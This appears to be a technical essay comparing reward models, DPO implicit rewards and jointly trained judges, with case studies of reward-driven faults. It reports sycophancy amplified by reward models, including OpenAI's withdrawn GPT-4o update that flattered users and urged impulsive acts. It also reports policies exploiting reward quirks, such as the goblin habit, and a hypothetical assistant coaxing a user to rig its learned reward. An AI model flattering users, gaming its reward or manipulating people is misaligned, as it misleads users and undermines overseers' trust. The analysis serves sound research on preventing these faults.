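With a separate reward model, a team can check for problems and stop before the compute-intensive stage of training the language model on its scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a test the team could use for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues added a sign of a mistaken belief, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then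 scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Even a small gap between the rewards for agreement and correction can matter. Suppose the reference model endorses a mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 above correction. The optimal policy endorses the mistake 34% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls under light optimisation. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse the result. They tested the prediction with best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. Predicting the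 behaviour of a fully trained policy from such a test is harder.

The value of inspecting a reward model depends largely on choosing the right test. Before training, Han and colleagues made sure that their Love model had little preference for long or short responses, and after training, response length had changed by no more than 2%. They report no such check for goodbyes. In the Love model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. The policy with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

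Testing a reward model can give a team grounds to reject it, but the team still has to be willing to do so. Han and colleagues found that the Love model penalized justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so they used the model anyway and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety scores fell in both policies trained with the Love model.

A team using DPO can look for the same biases in its preference data. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses, and the team can count which side wins those comparisons before training starts. However, the data don't include scores for new responses written for a test. The DPO policy's implicit reward can score them, but only after training. Since a DPO run takes fairly little compute, discarding a bad one may waste little, which makes it less valuable to detect the bias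 earlier with a reward model.

### Tracing a fault and removing its source

When a reward combines several signals, a team can investigate a fault later if it has recorded each signal's score separately. Verma advises developers to log every response from training with its score from each component, so that they can answer new questions about an old run without repeating it.

OpenAI compared its reward signals in this way to explain why ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and usage data then linked it to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times the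 rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The word itself may not have caused the higher scores, since responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. A team that still has the scorer can find out by swapping "goblin" for "bug" in otherwise identical responses and scoring both versions. OpenAI does not mention doing this or specify whether the score came from a model trained on preference pairs or from a language model with grading instructions, but the comparison works with either.

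After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but the habit had spread by then. The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI had also fed model-written responses back into training as examples to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

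As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to talk about these creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. Dropping a reward signal stops further training towards it, but does not undo what a policy has already learned or clean the data the policy has written.

A team may prefer to correct a signal and keep the useful part. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a fixed penalty on responses that endorse a mistake. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the gap and holds agreement at 30%. They leave open how well the penalty preserves the other benefits of training. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

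Corrections can also create new faults. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused both shifts. Their explanation is that the superficial features that raise a reward tend to occur together, so suppressing one pushes the policy towards another. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this side effect. Correcting a bias in DPO can have the same effect, so models trained either way need to be tested again after every correction.

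### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT, even though it had trained the model with several separate rewards. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

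Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 above agreement, and two new signals each score agreement 1 above correction. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on one new signal, correction still wins by 0.2. With 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.2 on each new signal, agreement wins by 0.1. A team that tested each addition separately would approve both, but it would find the problem if it tested the combined reward. In the real update, some changes involved memory and fresher data, so testing the rewards alone might have missed part of the effect.

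OpenAI reports no test of this kind. People at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations required before a release measured it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

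In both incidents, separate reward signals helped OpenAI explain a fault after it had reached users. They did not prevent the fault, because nobody had tested them beforehand for a preference for creature words or for agreement. The explanation of the goblins is much better supported than that of GPT-4o's behavior, because OpenAI compared the reward scores in the goblin case but gave only an early assessment of what had probably happened with GPT-4o.

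Neither account compares OpenAI's training with a single-stage method, so neither shows how much the separate rewards helped. A team using DPO could have counted how often "goblin" appeared in chosen and in rejected responses. If it had recorded where each pair came from, it could have dropped the pairs responsible and retrained.

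## The view that judge and policy should be trained together

Researchers who favour joint training agree that a policy needs a judge, but they object to freezing it. A reward model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote. As the policy changes, its responses look less like those examples, and the judge may score them wrongly or fail to distinguish better ones from worse ones. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons for this reason. Most newer designs update the judge without new human labels, which is cheaper but makes it harder to check whether the judge's scores are still accurate.

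### How a fixed judge goes stale

Suppose early in training the policy answers the blue-sky question with A, B and C, and a judge scores them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. The policy learns to favour C. Later it writes eight versions of C, and the judge scores each of them 0.9. Every score now equals the average, so GRPO gives the policy no training signal, even if some versions are clearer than others.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem using a critic that writes advice. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again once for each diagnosis. A fixed external scorer grades every attempt. Training rewards the critic for the improvement, and the reward is larger near the top of the scale. An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 gets a reward of 0.29, while one from 0.1 to 0.15 gets 0.05.

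On four sets of simulated tasks, such as online shopping and science experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 77.9 with this method, 70.6 with GRPO and no critic, and 69.5 with a frozen critic. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.0, 74.1 and 73.0 respectively, so at both sizes a frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic.

Staleness may explain only part of that drop. The frozen critic seems to have had no training on these tasks, so the comparison also measures the value of training a critic. The shopping results are better evidence of staleness, because the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later. The scorer stayed fixed in every case, so the experiment provides evidence about stale advice but little about stale rewards.

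Other experiments have had good results with fixed judges. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a policy proposed ideas for improving machine-learning systems, and a frozen critic supplied the entire reward by majority vote. The policy still improved, although some of the comparisons covered only 40 training steps. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge in advance and combined its scores with a check of the final answer. Their agent's score on GAIA, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 34.0 to 36.9 with the judge's scores, and to 43.7 when the agent also trained on the judge's written criticism. A fixed judge can evidently remain useful for a whole training run, though how long it does so probably depends on how much the policy changes.

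### SPARK: one model that answers and judges

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early form of self-judging, in which a model scored its own responses and was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After the initial training on human data, nothing outside the model checked those scores.

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, add an outside check by using questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics. Their method has five steps:

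1. The model writes several answers to a question. Asked for 17 × 24, say, it answers 408, 398, 408 and 418.
2. A program compares them with the known answer and gives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0.
3. GRPO makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
4. Ordinary training would now discard the four answers. SPARK turns them into judging exercises: decide whether 398 is correct, choose between 408 and 418, or correct the 418.
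5. The same model trains on these exercises, whose solutions follow from the program's verdicts.

The exercises come from the model's latest attempts, so they get subtler as its mistakes do. Liu, Zang and colleagues describe a loop in which better judging produces better training signals for the policy. But in their equations the policy's reward always comes from the program, so learning to judge can help the policy only through the weights the two roles share.

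| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics (seven benchmarks) | Judging (two benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on answering | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

SPARK's advertised gain of 9.7 points in mathematics is measured against the untrained model. Its score also seems to include self-correction at test time, when the model judges its own answer and tries again if it rejects that answer. The model trained only on answering scored 56.6 with the same self-correction, 2.2 points below SPARK.

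Self-correction does show that judging improved. It lowered the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9, mainly because the model misjudged its own answers. The exercises also improved judging in other subjects, raising scores by 15 points on VL-RewardBench but by only 3.5 on RewardBench 2. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains a model on its own written criticism, reports a gain of 4.5% over a GRPO baseline.

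### RACE: training the criteria

Essays and advice have no answer key, so a judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that trains the rubric alongside the policy. An 8-billion-parameter model answers prompts and writes rubrics, and a separate, frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model applies the rubrics.

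Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight responses for each prompt, and the frozen judge scores the responses. If the scores differ enough, GRPO updates the policy. If the scores are nearly equal because the responses are nearly identical, RACE skips the prompt. If the responses vary but still score nearly the same, RACE counts the rubric as a failure and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

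RACE switches to the rubric phase when too many prompts get uniformly high scores. The model then writes eight new rubrics for each stored prompt, and the judge uses each one to score that prompt's two stored responses. A new rubric's reward is the gap between its two scores divided by the gap under the old rubric, capped at 1. If the old rubric gave 0.90 and 0.85, a new rubric that gives 0.88 and 0.84 gets a reward of 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. One that gives 0.8 and 0.6 would get 4 without the cap, so it gets 1. A rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward. When the rubrics stop improving, training returns to the policy.

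This procedure uses the old rubric's scores to decide which response is better, even though RACE stored the pair because those scores were so close. If the two scores tied exactly, a fixed rule picks the winner. A rubric can therefore receive a high reward for widening the gap in favor of the worse response, with no human label to correct the error.

The policies took eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge:

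| Source of the policy's reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model that gives a single score (Skywork-RM-V2) | 63.5 |
| Fixed rubrics from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 70.1 |
| Fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 71.0 |
| Rubrics and policy trained in turns of 50 steps (EvoLM) | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |

Training the rubrics improved results by 2.9 points over using the same model's fixed rubrics. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but took the baseline results from earlier reports, so gaps of a point or two are uncertain. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about open-ended writing, where developers most need rubrics.

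### AIHF: fitting a reward to demonstrations and preferences

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, keep a reward model with its own weights but train it in the same stage as the policy. Their method, AIHF, replaces the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward that explains two kinds of human data, the example answers people wrote and the comparisons they made:

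$$\max_\theta \; w_1 \log P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \pi_\theta) + \log P(\text{preferences} \mid r_\theta)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for that reward and $w_1$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy against the current reward. It then updates the reward model to raise the scores of human-written answers and chosen responses, and to lower those of rejected responses and the policy's own latest responses. If the policy starts producing bad answers that the reward model scores too highly, the next update includes those answers and lowers their scores.

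Joint fitting also changes how much each kind of data counts. Suppose 100 people answer the blue-sky question, 60 with C and 40 with A, and people prefer C in nine of ten separate comparisons. AIHF in effect pools the counts, so the policy writes C in 69 of 110 cases, or 63%. The usual sequence first learns odds of 60 to 40 from the answers and then, at β = 1, multiplies them by the odds of 9 to 1 from the comparisons, so the ten comparisons raise C's share from 60% to 93%.

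Pooling demonstrations and comparisons makes sense if what people write and what they choose reflect the same preference, but they may not. People might write a dull answer because it is quicker, yet prefer to read a clear one.

Li, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. An outside reward model gave AIHF's responses an average score of 1.17, against 0.71 for two-stage training and 0.46 for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19, 0.90 and 0.47, so AIHF's lead over two-stage training shrank.

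At 7 billion parameters, AIHF averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.2%. DPO with demonstrations added to its loss, still without a separate reward model, reached 64.3%, so most of the gain at this size came from the extra data. The paper's RLHF baseline at this size, Zephyr-β, was itself trained with DPO, so there is no two-stage result to compare with. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response, AIHF's reward model scored 72.6% and one trained on comparisons alone scored 71.2%.

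### Self-judging at large developers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 partly on the model's own judgments. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compares its own responses in pairs and ranks them, and the ranking provides the reward. Moonshot first taught the model to judge during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data.

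K2 judges responses against three sets of rubrics. One sets out the company's core values for the assistant, another is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the rest against its own learned preferences.

The main outside check on the critic is a set of tasks with verifiable results. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on K2's latest attempts at these tasks, much as SPARK does. Moonshot expects this to improve the critic's judgement of subjective work as well, but the section explaining the method does not compare the updated critic with a frozen one. Moonshot also trained a dedicated judge to find factual claims that the context does not support, and used it as a reward model alongside K2's self-judging.

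Moonshot and DeepSeek both use the same model as judge and policy, but keep some source of correction outside the model. For DeepSeek, this is a small set of human annotations.

### Shared mistakes

A model that judges its own outputs may approve an error for the same reason it made the error. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats this as the main risk of self-generated feedback, which can reinforce blind spots shared by the evaluator and the policy.

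Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions wrong. If a separate judge approves one in five of those wrong answers, training rewards a mistake on 6% of all questions. If the policy judges itself and approves four in five, that rises to 24%. Having the policy judge each answer many times may not help, because it can give the same wrong verdict each time.

A likely defense of SPARK and Kimi K2 is that checkable tasks expose such errors. This holds for tasks with an answer key. For other tasks, it depends on whether judging skill carries over from the checkable ones, and SPARK's uneven gains outside mathematics are the best measurement of that transfer so far.

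In RACE, a separate frozen model gives the final scores, which reduces the overlap but makes that model's quality important. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's rubrics and replaced the small judge with GPT-5.4, the average on RewardBench 2 rose from 49.2 to 65.7. With the small judge, RACE outscored EvoLM by only 3.2 points.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes another design that updates its rubrics during training. To guard against one bias, it instructs the judge not to guess whether an agent's run succeeded and to quote the offending step word for word. A person can then look up the quotation and check the verdict.

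### A judge that changes during the run

If the judge keeps learning, it may change considerably within days of being tested. RACE's rubrics for one problem, finding the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, show how much can change. At step 50, the rubric required the answer 144, a suitable method and an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square. By step 350, it specified the substitution y = 24 − x and the resulting quadratic, so a correct solution by another method could have lost marks it would have earned at step 50. At step 700, the rubric no longer named the substitution.

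Later versions aren't always better, either. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with fixed turns of 50 steps and examined it every 200 steps. The share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% to 99% by step 600, then fell to 82% by step 1,000. Over those 400 steps, the share of prompts whose responses all received the same score rose from 27% to 44%. A team that approved the rubric writer at step 600 would have missed the decline.

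RACE did better by this measure, with 24% of prompts tied near the start and 22% at step 700. In 95.5% of the ties, every response scored at least 0.8, so ties usually occurred because all the responses satisfied the rubric.

Designers can also slow the judge down. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers and supplies the only reward. One copy of the judge trains while another gives the rewards, and the second moves only part of the way towards the first at each update:

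$$\text{reward weights} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\text{reward weights} + \tau\,\text{training weights}$$

If τ were 0.1 and the training copy stopped changing, the reward copy would move 65% of the way toward it in ten updates. A gate also controls when the judge can learn. On integer multiplication, the method performed as well as training with a program that checks the answers.

The accuracy of such a judge is hard to interpret. As the policy's answers approach the reference answers, even a good judge's accuracy should drop towards 50%, the same as a useless judge's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* therefore also measures the correlation between the judge's scores and the size of the arithmetic error, which is more helpful.

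### Learning a reward while acting on it

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may gain by influencing what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. Suppose an assistant is learning whether a user wants accurate criticism or encouragement, and thinks each equally likely. It can score 0.6 if the answer is criticism and 0.9 if it is encouragement, so its expected score is 0.75. It could instead coax the user into asking for encouragement. Coaxing would lower its score by 0.1 under either goal, but the assistant would then score 0.8 for certain, which is more than it expects without coaxing.

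Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the system's actions cannot change the conclusion it should expect to reach, and uninfluenceable if the conclusion depends only on facts the system cannot change. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Current training gives a policy little direct incentive to plan this kind of manipulation, because GRPO rewards each response for its current score, not for its effect on a later judge. The policy's output can still shift the judge without any planning. SPARK is well protected on checkable questions, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model writes. AIHF fits its reward to a fixed set of human data, but its accompanying proof guarantees only that training converges to a stationary point, so the reward it learns could depend on the path training takes. RACE is the most exposed of the three,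 because the policy's own responses, ranked by earlier rubrics, determine what later rubrics reward.

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue the opposite in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They imagine a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing that person's favourite filling. A robot that must finish learning the reward before it acts can only wait or guess, but one that learns while it acts can make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling later.

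The two arguments are compatible. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot can discover the person's wishes but not alter them, which is the condition that Armstrong and colleagues set for safe learning. The robot also needs a sound model of how people express their wishes, or it will draw the wrong conclusion from what they say. SPARK, RACE and AIHF do not let the policy ask a person anything during training, so they do not get the benefit that Shah and colleagues describe.

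## Does a policy's implicit reward judge as well as a separate model?

Defenders of DPO reply that a trained policy still contains a reward model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. This reply is adequate only if the implicit reward scores the better of two responses higher, even when both differ from the responses in the training data. A team that wants to test or reuse a reward model needs it to judge such responses.

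*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) presents the implicit reward as the safer judge because it changes with the policy, while explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift (a difference between training data and later data). But a reward that changes with the policy can still score responses wrongly. The tests below measure accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

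### A gap that opens on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained each of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs in two ways, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. They did this with three datasets: Anthropic's dialogue data, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 picks the better response. They then tested each judge on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on five other datasets.

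On held-out pairs from the same dataset, implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% across the nine combinations of model and training data. On the other datasets, the implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and the explicit ones 66.3%. The explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons, and the largest gap was 7 points. The mean gap of about 3 points is about a sixth of the explicit models' 16-point advantage over guessing on this data.

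Testing on familiar data can also lead to choosing the wrong judge. When Lin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's data, the implicit reward scored 3.6 points higher than the separate reward model on held-out pairs from that data, but 2 points lower on other data.

Lin and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out what kind of unfamiliarity mattered. In one test, they trained judges on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts the same and had a different model write the responses. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both tests.

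There were exceptions. With Chatbot Arena as the training data, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma's implicit reward did about a point better than the explicit model on two of the other datasets, and it scored 60.1% on RewardBench against the explicit model's 56.3%. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the explicit model did better on RewardBench, scoring 69.4% against the implicit reward's 63.8%.

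The gap matters when a team uses the judge to label new data. Lin and colleagues had the small Gemma model write eight responses to each prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit judge to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Before this training, the model beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, after adjustment for length. Two rounds raised that to 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one.

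### Judging an answer without being able to write it

One suggested reason for the gap is that a DPO policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. If writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, the implicit reward should judge answers less accurately.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this reasoning fails. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, and a tiny probability can grow by a large factor and stay tiny. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, and training raises this to 2.7 times in a million but leaves the policy otherwise almost unchanged. At β = 1, the trained policy can score every correct answer 1 point above every wrong one, and so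 rank them perfectly, while still almost never writing a correct answer.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward was higher for it 98.0% of the time. When they asked the DPO-trained model to write a route for each network, it never produced a valid one.

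So an implicit reward can judge well even if the policy has not learned to write well. The difficulty of writing does not explain why the implicit reward judges worse elsewhere, though it could still explain differences between the trained policies.

### Scores that follow the words

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to the way each score changes during training. Before a language model predicts a token, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model calculates its score directly from the representation of the whole response. After one training step on a preference pair, its score for some new response changes by

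$$\Delta r(\text{new}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and h is a hidden representation. The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The new response gains if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's, and the particular words matter only through the representation.

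The implicit reward's formula has an extra factor for every pairing of a token $a$ in the new response with a token $b$ in a training response:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] \;-\; \pi(a \mid c_b) \;-\; \pi(b \mid c_a) \;+\; \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_a)\,\pi(v \mid c_b)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the texts before each token. This factor is positive for identical tokens. It can be negative for different tokens, most likely when each would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as synonyms would. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

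A case with one-word answers makes the effect visible. A user asks whether air scatters blue light more than red. The labeller prefers "yes" to "no", and the policy might also have written "sure" or "nope". Suppose that training changes only the model's output layer, as in the formulas above. Then a DPO step raises the output score for "yes" and lowers the one for "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two alone. With a total change of 1 in each direction and β = 1, the results are:

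| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| sure | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 | 0.9 |
| no (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 | −1.0 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 | −0.9 |

Some of the probability that "yes" gained came from "sure". The implicit reward now scores "sure" and "nope" equally, although "sure" agrees with the preferred answer and "nope" contradicts it. The last column assumes that the hidden representation contains a number for agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", -1 for "no", and -0.9 for "nope". An explicit reward that separates "yes" from "no" by the same 2 points then also ranks the unseen "sure" above the unseen "nope".

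Their Theorem 2 generalises this. Both rewards eventually fit the training pairs perfectly, but on pairs of words that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best linear separator of the training representations ranks correctly, which guarantees good accuracy only if the representations are well organised.

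The assumptions are narrow:

- Hidden representations stay fixed. Training changes only the explicit model's scoring layer or the policy's output layer.
- Every response, in training and in the test, is a single token.
- Both judges are able to fit the training pairs perfectly.
- Training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

The theorem identifies a mechanism but does not establish how strong it will be in practice, where responses run to hundreds of tokens, many of those tokens also appear in the training data, and training changes the whole network.

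### Reworded answers and new subjects

Razin and colleagues dropped the first two assumptions in a small experiment. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with statements from a personality questionnaire. The chosen responses all agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones all disagreed ("My judgement: never"). They trained every weight in four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested the models on rewordings of the responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

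With the original wordings, both the explicit and implicit rewards scored 100%, even on new prompts. With the rewordings, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, far below the 50% in the theorem, because they consistently scored disagreement higher. The test had only two rewordings on each side, so the near-total reversal may be partly due to those particular phrases. Still, testing the implicit rewards only on new prompts with familiar answers would have missed this failure.

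They then ran experiments on realistic data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of judges on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. To create rewordings, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
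|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence against the implicit reward, which was almost perfectly accurate on one set of mathematics solutions but close to guessing on another. The explicit reward did well on both.

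In the third row, the implicit reward leads by 10 points. Most of that lead came from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where it scored 73.7% against the separate model's 51.3%, and some came from code, where it scored 83.0% against 75.4%. It also scored higher on code after training on mathematics, by 74.0% to 60.4%. Razin and colleagues do not determine the cause. Sensitivity to particular tokens might help with code, because a correct program and a buggy one often differ by only a token or two.

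Lin and colleagues found gaps of less than 3 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs for one or two passes, whereas Razin and colleagues made five passes through 2,000 pairs and reached over 99% accuracy on them. A model that has nearly memorised a small dataset has more opportunity to rely on its exact wording. The two teams also disagree about new subjects. On RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues' small Gemma model did 11 points better with an explicit reward after training on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward's advantage on unfamiliar subjects is therefore not reliable.

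Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An explicit reward uses only the representation at the end of the response, while an implicit reward depends on the representation at every token, so they built an explicit model that averaged the representations of all the tokens. They also built an implicit reward with no reference model in its formula. The pattern stayed the same in both cases.

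They also trained judges that read a response and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. These judges handled rewording about as well as the ordinary explicit models after training on UltraFeedback, and scored 91.8% on the RewardBench mathematics problems, where the implicit reward did poorly. A language model's output layer can evidently produce a robust score, and the implicit reward's weakness comes from using the probability of the response itself.

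### Benchmarks that disagree

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about which judge is better. It compared existing models from the Tülu 2.5 family, some trained as explicit reward models and some with DPO on the same preference data. GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's good and bad responses, and the bad ones often contain a subtle error, such as saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. Each response comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, to expose judges that reward style.

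| Preference data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scored 2 to 5 points higher with all four datasets. This need not contradict Razin and colleagues, whose implicit rewards did best in mathematics and code after training on chat data. Those subjects make up half of the RM-Bench score. RM-Bench also often requires the judge to spot a single wrong word, which may suit a judge that is sensitive to wording. But nobody has run an experiment to confirm either explanation, such as paraphrasing the RM-Bench responses and scoring them again.

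Public rankings generally favour explicit models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench and used it to rank over 80 models. An explicit 8-billion-parameter model, ArmoRM, came top with 89.0, while the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO scored 76.1. The difference was larger on test sets from older preference datasets, where ArmoRM scored 74.3 and Tülu 2 scored 52.8. However, the ranked models had different starting points and training data, and some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as the older test sets.

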